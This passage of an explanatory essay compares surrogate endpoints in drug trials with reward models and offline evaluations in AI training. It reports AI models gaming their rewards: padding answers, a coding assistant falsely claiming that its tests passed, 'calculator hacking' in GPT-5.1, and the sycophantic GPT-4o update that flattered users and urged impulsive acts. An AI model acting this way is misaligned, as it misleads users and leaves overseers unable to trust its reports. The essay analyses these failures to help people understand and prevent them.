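Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust outputs on which they disagree. If three models score an output 9, 8 and 1, the developer can use the lowest score, which removes most of the incentive to produce that output. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similar cautious methods reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) say in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles do not help with errors that all their members share. If every comparison in the training data links length with quality, all three models may give a padded answer a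 9.

Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not solve the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization in methods that do this. Aouad and colleagues report that performance with these methods also rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

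### New data

A more direct way to treat causal confusion is to add comparisons that separate the misleading feature from quality. In the example of facts and words, researchers could write pairs of answers with the same facts but different lengths, and mark them as equally good. Only a reward model that ignores length can fit both the old pairs and the new ones. This is an experiment on the marker that old drug trials could not provide, and it is far cheaper to run on text than on patients. But researchers have to know which feature to vary, because pairs that differ in length would not reveal that a reward model favours apologies.

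Fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs do not require anyone to guess the feature in advance. If the policy has started to pad its answers, raters will see padded answers and mark them down. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model in *k* rounds:

extra true reward = β × d × log k

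With sample values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gain from a single reward model peaks at 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5, then falls to 1.7 at *d* = 6. If the developer covers the same distance of 6 in four rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts a gain of 5.0, because each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve.

That threefold gain is a prediction that assumes α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The formula must also fail for very large *k*, because otherwise developers could increase the true reward without limit by dividing the same distance into ever smaller rounds. Even so, it helps explain why fresh labels may help more than a larger stock of old ones. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, which assumes that researchers choose all the pairs in advance, 500 times as much data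 raised the ceiling by only 37 percent.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states during training, so that it can keep up with the policy using fewer resources. This could help the reward model detect that the policy has changed, but internal states are not judgements of quality, so they cannot fully replace new comparisons.

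Whichever remedy developers use, they need to test the trained policy independently of the reward model used to train it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends such tests, along with close inspection of outputs that score unusually high but show little other evidence of quality.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can avoid learned rewards for some tasks. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. By 2026, these checkable rewards were a standard part of training for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. Learned rewards were still widely used for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is helpful. The leading companies rarely publish enough about their training to show how much of it relies on each kind of reward.

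Checkable rewards remove the risk of a reward model learning the wrong feature from human comparisons, but they are still proxies. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers usually don't check the intermediate steps and can misread an answer, and that code tests are never complete. A program can pass every test and still be wrong in an untested case.

A reward based on an accurate check can still train a model badly. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared a reward that gave half a point for each instruction followed with one that gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn that one and neglect the other, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In some other cases,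 however, the model learned both instructions quickly with the half-point reward and failed with the all-or-nothing one.

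## Deployed AI products: offline scores that stopped predicting what users got

Companies usually test a new version of an AI product in two ways before releasing it to everyone. In an offline evaluation, the system works through a stored set of tasks, and a program, a person or another AI model scores its answers. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares what the two groups do. An A/B test is a randomized trial, so it can show that an offline score was misleading if the test measures something closer to what users need than the offline score does.

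In April 2025, both kinds of test missed a serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

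OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

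Changing the weights alone can cause this. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 4 and 7. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins 5.6 to 4.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 5.5 to 5.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI bases these tests on thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product, so the results partly reflected what the new reward signal had trained the model to produce, much as if a drug trial had used the surrogate as its main outcome.

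Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, four employees said that users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, so the two accounts differ on how specific the warning was.

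OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this a mistake. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and gave hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is hard to quantify.

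### What one company's account can establish

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the update passed the usual tests and still behaved badly, since the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. The newspaper's sources also support this part of the story.

The evidence about the cause is much weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". To separate the effects of even three changes, it would have to compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and its account includes no such comparison. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its tests at the time could not detect sycophancy reliably. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That statement is compatible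 with the later explanation but is not separate evidence for it.

The account also does not show that this was overoptimization, because OpenAI published no measurements of the model's true quality as training went on. The new mix of signals may have been a bad target from the start. A single incident that became public because it went wrong also cannot show how often good test results mislead companies.

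### Treating each product change as a trial

A company can estimate how often an offline score misleads by looking back at many product changes that it both scored offline and A/B tested. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains how to do this using trial-level surrogacy, which medical statisticians apply to drugs. Each product change, such as a new prompt or a different model, is treated as a trial. Its effect on the offline score corresponds to a drug's effect on the surrogate, and its effect in the A/B test corresponds to the drug's effect on the clinical outcome.

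Companies usually validate an offline score by checking that it agrees with people's judgements of individual answers. Schultzberg argues that this does not show whether a change that raises the score will help users. He proves that surrogacy can hold within each trial without holding across trials, and vice versa.

In his first example, the Prentice condition holds perfectly in every A/B test, because each change affects the outcome only through the score. Four kinds of change are equally common:

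| Change | Effect on score | Effect of one point of score on outcome | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A developer who sees the score rise by 1 or 2 still has an even chance of doing harm. In the opposite example, random noise affects the score and the outcome separately, but every change raises both by the same amount, so the gain in score exactly predicts the gain in outcome. The Prentice condition still fails, because among users with the same score, those with the new version do better.

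To learn from past changes, a company has to assume that the next change comes from the same class, so that it is effectively another random draw from the same population. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. From a hundred prompt edits, a company may learn how the score behaves for prompt edits but very little about what happens when it replaces the underlying model. The assumption fails for a new kind of change, just as it does for a new class of drug.

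Combining different kinds of change does not solve the problem. Schultzberg gives an example in which one kind tends to lower both the score and the outcome, another tends to raise both, and the two effects are unrelated within each kind. R² is 0 for each kind but 0.81 for the two combined. In the D-M-Y model, pooling instead hid two perfect relationships. Schultzberg also simulated two kinds of change with R² of 0.72 and 0.02. He fitted one rule to both together that should have kept failures to 5 percent of releases, but the failure rate was 10.6 percent for the kind with the lower R².

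### Noise and biased judges

A real relationship can look weak because both effects are hard to measure. In Schultzberg's main example, the true R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 80 percent of the variation that the company sees is real. Online, the true effects and the errors each have a variance of 0.09, so only half of the variation is real. The company would therefore find an R² of

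0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might abandon a useful score. The remedy is to subtract the known error variances before calculating R², much as the regression models for drug trials allow for chance error. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53.

The correction can also make a score look too good. It assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may be false if a company scores the same user sessions that its A/B test measures. When Schultzberg set the correlation between the errors to 0.5, the correction estimated a true R² of 0.6 as 0.98.

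More data cannot fix a biased judge. Suppose an AI judge passes 90 percent of good answers and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on both versions of a product, it slightly understates the improvement. If it recognizes only 87 percent of the new version's good answers, a real improvement looks like a decline:

| | Good answers | Passed by an equally accurate judge | Passed by the biased judge |
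|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 58.55% | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +2.0 | +1.7 | −0.25 |

AI judges tend to favour their own writing, so a new version that writes less like the judge could score lower even if its answers are no worse. Scoring more answers would only measure this false decline more precisely. Finasteride posed a similar problem for prostate biopsies. To detect the bias, people have to label answers from both versions.

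### Deciding when to skip the A/B test

Schultzberg turns the corrected relationship into a rule with three possible results: release the change, discard it, or run an A/B test. In his main example, the company accepts a 10 percent risk that a released change does not help. It can then release any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and discard any that lowers it by at least 3.02. Even with a true R² of 0.6, the company can decide about 20 percent of cases with this rule and has to run A/B tests on the rest.

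He tried the rule on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The effects on ratings and clicks were both measured well, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² between them was only 0.023. Under the rule, a change could skip an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change had to be tested.

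This is the right result when a score has no demonstrated value, but it doesn't show that offline scores are useless in general. Schultzberg deliberately paired a judge that rated clarity with an outcome that measured clicks, and a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. He also combined ten kinds of headline change, because each kind had only 9 to 27 examples.

### Does the type of change matter in practice?

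The clearest field evidence comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 A/B tests of a deployed AI assistant. The offline score was a model's prediction of how likely a user was to return within six hours, averaged over thousands of stored conversations. The study compared this score with each new version's effect on engagement over seven days. Some new versions used a model from the same capability tier as the old version, and others used a stronger or weaker one.

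| Batch of A/B tests | Type of change | Comparisons | Clear predictions from the raw score | Confirmed online | Clearly wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Different tier | 22 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| First | Same tier | 68 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Different tier | 35 | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Second | Same tier | 78 | 40 | 23 | 0 |

When the tier changed, a developer would have done better by reversing the score. The A/B tests found no clear effect for the remaining same-tier predictions, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

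Li, Nath and colleagues also had a corrected score, which adjusted for the tier and two other features of each change. It made no wrong-direction predictions in either batch. The result is more convincing because they had fixed the correction before these tests began, although they decided to analyse the tiers separately only after seeing the outcomes. But the correction worked because earlier A/B tests had included changes of tier. The company would have no data from which to calculate a correction for a kind of change it had never tried.

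Engagement is also a poor measure of whether the assistant is good for people, as Li, Nath and colleagues acknowledge. The sycophantic GPT-4o reportedly brought users back more often, so a score that predicted engagement perfectly would have been higher for that model.

Offline scores can still predict customer satisfaction after a change of model. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system at the digital bank Nubank. Across 11 versions, those with lower failure rates according to AI judges had more satisfied customers. One change, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, improved the online results and nearly all the offline scores. However, all the versions did the same narrow job, and the team used the offline scores to drop weak versions before testing them on customers, so nobody knows whether customers would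 have disliked those versions too.

At GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, the offline scores were less informative. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, compared five benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests from two phases of development. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the first phase, users tended to keep more suggested code from models that withheld suggestions more often (rank correlation 0.28). In the second phase, they tended to keep less (−0.19). With at most ten tests in each phase, this reversal could easily be chance, and noise could also be hiding a real relationship.

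In online advertising, *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) reports that offline and online performance moved in the same direction for two types of system. The agreement was weaker for systems that select products based on users' past engagement than for those that use the products' content. The comparison covered only two rounds of improvement for each type.

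### When users respond to the new version

An offline score and an A/B test can also disagree even when both are accurate. Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a better model may encourage people to ask harder questions. In her example, 100 users of each model ask for help with a routine email. If the reply is excellent, they next ask for help with a difficult one. If it is merely usable, they make another routine request, and if it is unusable, they leave.

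| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable replies to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests (routine, difficult) | 80, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Usable replies in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of the two rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at both tasks, but it loses the A/B test because its users attempt harder tasks. An offline evaluation that gave both models the same requests would favour the new model. The A/B test and the offline evaluation must agree if the new model's offline advantage is large enough compared with the shift in requests and with how much its performance varies between requests.

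Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had measured how much such shifts matter when predicting a model's misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Among misbehaviours whose rates later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's older tests of the same categories. For GPT-5.4, though, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

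The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, such as unrealistic tools. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For these misbehaviours, the unrealistic test environment therefore caused more forecast error than changes in what users asked.

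### Random audits

Once a company starts releasing changes based on their scores alone, it loses the data that would show whether the scores still predict results for users. Under Schultzberg's rule, only changes with middling scores go to an A/B test. If developers find ways to raise the score a lot without helping users, the company will release most of the harmful changes without testing them.

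In Schultzberg's simulation, large gains in the score stopped producing better outcomes partway through each run. The simulated company went on releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes. About 31 percent of the released changes failed to help, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to 10 percent or less. A statistical alarm monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs.

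He proposes running A/B tests on a random sample of the high-scoring changes anyway. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of them, the alarm went off in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. Bad releases after that point fell from 59 to 23 per run. The sample has to be random because a company that audited only the changes it already doubted would learn little about the rest. The audits are a modest burden, since the company can release the change to most users while a small group keeps the old version.

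An audit can only detect harm to the outcome it measures. If OpenAI had audited the GPT-4o update using thumbs ratings and return visits, the update would probably have passed again.

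## How far the two failures are the same

With small changes, the D-M-Y example describes a reward model. Let D be the quality of an answer, M its score and Y the true reward, with higher values now better. In the comparisons that trained the reward model, only quality affected the score, so M equals D, and Y rises by 0.8 for every point of M. Early in training, the policy gains 10 points of score by writing better answers, and Y rises by 8, as predicted. Later, the policy starts to work like a drug with a new mechanism, because it learns a turn of phrase that adds 10 to M without changing D. The predicted gain in Y is still 8, but the actual gain is zero, or less if the phrase misleads people.

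In the drug version, the marker did some harm of its own, so lowering it directly still helped a little. A reward model's score has no effect on the person who reads the answer, so it is useful only while it tracks D.

In both fields, people learn how a measure relates to the real outcome when it is changed in one way, then rely on that relationship when it is changed in another. More data from the old situation cannot reveal the mistake. The transportability assumption also applies to reward models. Answers with a given score must be as good, on average, from the trained policy as from the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between score and quality can differ even between two ways of using the same reward model. At low scores, answers from reinforcement learning were worse than best-of-n answers with the same score, although reinforcement learning later reached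 a higher peak in true reward.

### Searching for high scores

A drug is one intervention, whereas training searches a vast number of outputs for any that score well. Searching makes even random errors matter more, because the highest scores tend to go to outputs whose errors happen to be favourable. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with a given score:

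quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If a reward model's score is an output's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the output's expected quality is half its score. The best-scoring of 10 outputs then has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. The best-scoring of 60,000 has an average score of about 6 and an average quality of about 3. Searching more outputs therefore finds a better one on average, but its score also overstates its quality by more.

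Drug companies also search for compounds that improve the marker, and they usually drop those that don't. Picking the drug that most improved the marker would have been a bad rule in osteoporosis, because it would have favoured sodium fluoride over alendronate.

*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing by a marker can do worse than choosing at random, even if every treatment that improves the marker also improves the outcome. Its example is about choosing which patients to treat when there is only enough treatment for half of them, but the arithmetic also applies to a company with two drugs and money for one trial. Suppose drug A improves the marker by 15 and the outcome by 5, while drug B improves both by 10. Choosing by the marker would select drug A and improve the outcome by 5, while choosing at random would improve it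 by 7.5 on average.

Drug development and reinforcement learning both select for a better score, on a surrogate marker or from a reward model, but reinforcement learning does it much more intensively. A molecule stays the same once a company has chosen it. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises the score, so it can keep increasing the same error.

### Facts outside the text

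A blood test measures only a small part of what happens in a patient, while a reward model receives the whole answer. If quality depends only on the request and the answer, a perfectly accurate reward model could exist, and training could never exploit it because only better answers would raise the score. No blood count can be that reliable, since a drug can always have effects elsewhere in the body. But developers may not find the accurate reward model even where one exists. In the example of facts and words, the reward model received complete answers and still learned to reward length.

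A reward model that receives only the text cannot be fully accurate when quality depends on facts outside the text. Suppose a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed, and in the training data this was true 90 percent of the time. True and false reports read the same, so the most accurate score the reward model can give the claim is 0.9. If training produces a policy that makes the claim without running any tests, and the code does not work, the score stays at 0.9 while the true reward falls to 0. To distinguish true reports from false ones, the reward model would also need the test log. Gao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

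### Sudden and gradual change

Regulators can identify a new mechanism before any patient takes the drug. A policy drifts gradually, so developers can't point to a step where a new mechanism begins. But they can pause at any point, check the true reward and go back to an earlier version. A new drug doesn't allow such a gradual approach, because even a low dose exposes patients to its new mechanism.

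Both fields see both gradual and sudden changes. In the epoetin trial, a higher dose of the same drug was enough to make the marker misleading. AI developers also make sudden changes, as Meta did when it switched its assistant to a model from a different tier and the offline score pointed the wrong way. Gradual training can also have sudden effects. Gao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues that found phase transitions, or abrupt shifts in behaviour, in some reinforcement learning tasks. A developer who checks the true reward at intervals might notice such a shift only after it has happened.

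Regulators also can't predict everything a drug will do from its mechanism. Torcetrapib and anacetrapib were both CETP inhibitors, but torcetrapib increased deaths while anacetrapib reduced heart attacks.

### Days or years

The most important practical difference is probably how quickly the proxy can be checked. Developers can have people compare a policy's latest answers within days, whereas the interleukin-2 trials followed patients for about seven years. A developer can therefore correct a misleading reward model during training, but a regulator usually has to decide whether to trust a marker before the outcomes are known.

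The quick labels are also surrogates, though. Raters can prefer an answer that merely looks right, and users gave good ratings to the sycophantic GPT-4o. If the true reward is whether an assistant leaves people better off after a year, developers have to wait a year to measure it. They have an advantage in speed only for qualities that people can judge immediately.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

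Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types.

| Type | How the measure fails | Drugs | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high values also chooses favourable errors | Possibly the BELLINI subgroup that looked best and then disappointed in CANOVA | Part of the gap between score and true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments |
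| Extremal | High values lie outside the range where the relationship held | No clear case | The fall in true reward in the same experiments (disputed) |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal | Fluoride, evacetrapib, and interleukin-2 if the extra cells were useless | Padded answers, if length merely accompanied quality |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | No clear case | Padded answers again, on a broad definition |

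The drug failures are mostly causal, because giving a drug is an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest version metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades without teaching them anything. Interleukin-2 fits this description if the extra CD4 cells did nothing, but not if they helped and side effects cancelled the benefit.

Torcetrapib is harder to classify. It did harm through a cause of heart disease that the lipid tests did not measure. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss overlooked causes, but mainly as a source of regressional or extremal error when people select among existing cases, whereas torcetrapib acted on the overlooked cause directly.

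For reward models, the main dispute is over why the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal type. In their formula for bell-curve errors, expected quality always rises with the score, so regressional error alone could not cause a fall. They expect causal errors to look much like regressional ones in their experiments. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the true reward can fall even if its relationship to the score stays the same at high scores. If the score is always the goal plus an error, and very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores. Kwa and colleagues found no such heavy tails in the reward models they tested. This makes the heavy-tail explanation less likely but does not establish the extremal one, because a reward model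 that makes the same mistake everywhere could also cause the fall, as in the example of content and padding.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues' curves do not fit that description well, because the true reward fell smoothly and a formula based on smaller searches correctly predicted the results of larger ones.

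Long answers can fit three of the four types. Gao and colleagues use length as an example of both extremal failure, where longer answers are better only up to a point, and causal failure, where length merely accompanies informative content. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", in which an agent rewarded for raising a measure does so through a cause that had not varied before. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them. A policy that pads its answers to raise its score is arguably another example. Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for policies that actively manipulate the reward model, and thought their own models too weak to do so, but that judgement was about models from 2022 and does not apply to those of 2026.

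The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial type is too broad to be useful and that the regressional type may not be what the original law was about. The types still help developers choose a remedy. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, collecting fresh comparisons in several rounds reduces the extremal part of the error but leaves the regressional part unchanged. Developers can deal with that part by discounting high scores.

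### Surrogates learned from data

Statisticians have begun to build surrogates much as developers build reward models. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) combine several early measurements into one score, fix the formula before a trial begins, and use the score as the trial's outcome. The method needs two sets of past data. One records early measurements in people with and without the treatment, and could come from a small early trial. The other links measurements to eventual outcomes, and could come from past patients' health records.

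The obvious method, predicting the outcome from the measurements, goes wrong if something else affects both. Margueritte and colleagues' best method first predicts the outcome from patients' baseline characteristics and early measurements together. It then simulates each patient's measurements with and without the treatment. Finally, it chooses the formula whose change under treatment best matches the predicted change in the outcome for each kind of patient.

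In simulations where the treatment had no effect on the outcome, ordinary linear regression was wrong by 0.55 on average and the new method by 0.20. Where the true effect averaged 5.67, regression was wrong by 1.22 and the new method by 0.40.

The team also used data from a trial of early support for premature babies with low birth weight. They built the score from 70 percent of the children, using measurements up to the age of two, and tested it on the rest. The programme had raised IQ at the age of three by 6.47 points. The new method estimated 5.49 (2.75 to 8.03) and linear regression 5.41 (0.89 to 9.37), so the new method was more precise but only slightly closer to the measured effect. All the treated children had received the same programme, so the analysis did not test the score on a new mechanism.

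For a drug with a new mechanism, the method's reliability depends on two assumptions. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the measurements, and the same measurements must predict the same outcome in the old data and the new trial. An off-target effect violates the first assumption unless the measurements capture it. Even when both assumptions hold, in some cases no formula based only on the early measurements gives an unbiased estimate for every kind of patient.

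### Learned scores and a new drug

Learned risk scores have been applied to torcetrapib, a drug whose mechanism was absent from their training data. In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) analysed stored blood taken from 494 patients in the ILLUMINATE trial before treatment and three months into it. They applied two existing scores without adjusting either. The Framingham score uses traditional risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The other score combines nine proteins that an earlier project had selected from about 1,130 to predict heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and death in people with stable heart disease.

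| | Change in risk with torcetrapib (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Framingham score | −1.5 |
| Nine-protein score | +1.08 |
| Cardiovascular events observed in the trial | +1.2 |

The Framingham score failed just as a single marker would, because torcetrapib's improvement in cholesterol lowered the score by more than the rise in blood pressure raised it. The protein score correctly indicated harm after three months, while participants had been followed for a median of 18 months when the trial stopped.

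The close match between +1.08 and +1.2 is partly luck. About half of the sampled patients later had an event, versus roughly 1 in 20 in the whole trial. The score rose by 1.55 points in patients with events and by 0.52 in those without, so reweighting to match the trial gives an increase of only about 0.6. The team also did the analysis long after the trial had failed. SomaLogic, which makes the protein test, funded the analysis and employed several of the researchers.

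The protein score may have done better because some of its proteins respond to damage, whatever the cause. One of them, troponin, leaks from injured heart muscle. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) used Mendelian randomization to separate proteins that cause harm from those that reflect it. The study started with 131 proteins that torcetrapib had changed in ways its effects on lipids did not explain. Only 95 could be tested as causes, and 17 of those appeared to affect health. Of the full 131, 96 appeared to respond to disease or its risk factors.

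A protein that responds to damage could be a useful marker for many drug mechanisms, but it would still be misleading if a drug changed the protein directly. The evidence about causes is also weak. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but of the six proteins that appeared to affect blood pressure, only four had changed in the direction that would raise it. If either direction were equally likely, at least four of the six would change that way by chance about a third of the time.

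Williams, Ostroff and colleagues (2022), in *A proteomic surrogate for cardiovascular outcomes that is sensitive to multiple mechanisms*, used machine learning to choose 27 proteins from about 5,000. They suggested that the resulting score could become a "universal" surrogate for cardiovascular risk. Single proteins were inconsistent, but the score behaved as expected in eight comparisons, including weight loss, a chemotherapy that damages the heart, and the diabetes drug exenatide.

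Eight comparisons, mostly of direction, are much weaker evidence than a trial-level association. For exenatide, the score predicted that four-year risk would fall by 1.49 percentage points, while the trial found a reduction of less than 1 point over about three years, which could be due to chance. Only six of the eight comparisons tested a treatment, and none of those treatments was a drug like torcetrapib, which improved cholesterol but did harm. If companies start choosing drugs by this score, they will also tend to select drugs that it overrates, just as training with a reward model tends to favor outputs that the reward model overrates.

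### Buying the true outcome

In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) use a surrogate only to help decide when to pay to observe the true outcome. They study a contextual bandit, a system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and learns from the result. After each action, the system sees the surrogate for free and can then pay to see the true outcome if its budget allows.

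Their method is more likely to buy an outcome if the policies it is comparing would have chosen different actions, and if the surrogate leaves a lot of uncertainty. When it does not buy, it uses the outcome predicted from the surrogate. When it does, it uses

predicted outcome + (true outcome − predicted outcome) / probability of buying

Suppose the prediction is 0.8, the true outcome is 0.6 and the system has a 25 percent chance of buying the true outcome. The formula's estimate is 0 when the system buys and 0.8 when it does not. The average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is correct. A bad surrogate therefore makes learning noisier but does not bias it, and Lee and Kosorok's guarantee holds however poor the predictions are.

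Obtaining fewer outcomes slows learning. The guarantee is an upper limit on regret, the total true reward lost compared with always following the best available policy. The limit is proportional to 1 + √(T/B), where T is the number of rounds and B is the number of outcomes the system can obtain. This factor is 2 if the system obtains every outcome and 6.8 if it obtains 3 percent. Lee and Kosorok also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a penalty of about √(T/B).

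A surrogate can help here even if it contains no information about which action is better. In one constructed example, it shows only whether the true outcome would be worth knowing. A system that checks the surrogate before deciding whether to buy the true outcome has an expected regret of at most 0.5. A system that must decide before seeing the surrogate can have an expected regret of at least T/(8B), where T is the number of rounds and B is the budget. With 100,000 rounds and a budget of 100, that is 125.

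Lee and Kosorok tested the method on video recommendations. The surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the share of the video watched. They compared the method with a version that did not use the current surrogate to decide when to collect the true outcome. The full method had the clearest advantage when it could collect 4 to 8 percent of the true outcomes, and there was little difference at 2 or 24 percent. The share watched is only a rough guide to whether a video was worth watching. The method also assumes that the true outcome is available as soon as the system requests it, which is rarely possible in medicine.

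### Safeguards that carry over

AI developers could adopt the medical practice of stating what a surrogate is valid for, by listing the policies, the kinds of request and the range of KL divergence for which they have tested a reward model. Such a list would have been useful in Malik and colleagues' experiments, where reward models with high benchmark scores often failed on a policy from a different lineage.

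The FDA asks for survival data when a company seeks approval for a cancer drug based on a faster measure. Developers can also do this by setting aside some human judgements for testing and never training on them. Random audits of product changes are like trials after approval, but they are easier to run because they deny nobody a treatment.

Medical researchers could borrow the idea of ensembles from reward modeling, using several markers and treating disagreement between their predictions as a warning. LDL cholesterol and apoB gave different predictions for evacetrapib, as did the Framingham and protein scores for torcetrapib. Agreement is less informative because all the markers may miss the same off-target effect. Lee and Kosorok's rule might also help researchers with a limited budget decide which patients to follow for longer, provided they record each patient's probability of selection.

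Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point, as a KL penalty does, transfers less well to medicine. The equivalent would be to accept a marker only for drugs that closely resemble those it was validated on, but a new mechanism is often the reason for developing a drug. Regulators can decline to rely on a marker for an unfamiliar drug and wait for an outcome trial, whereas an ordinary reward model scores every output, however unfamiliar.
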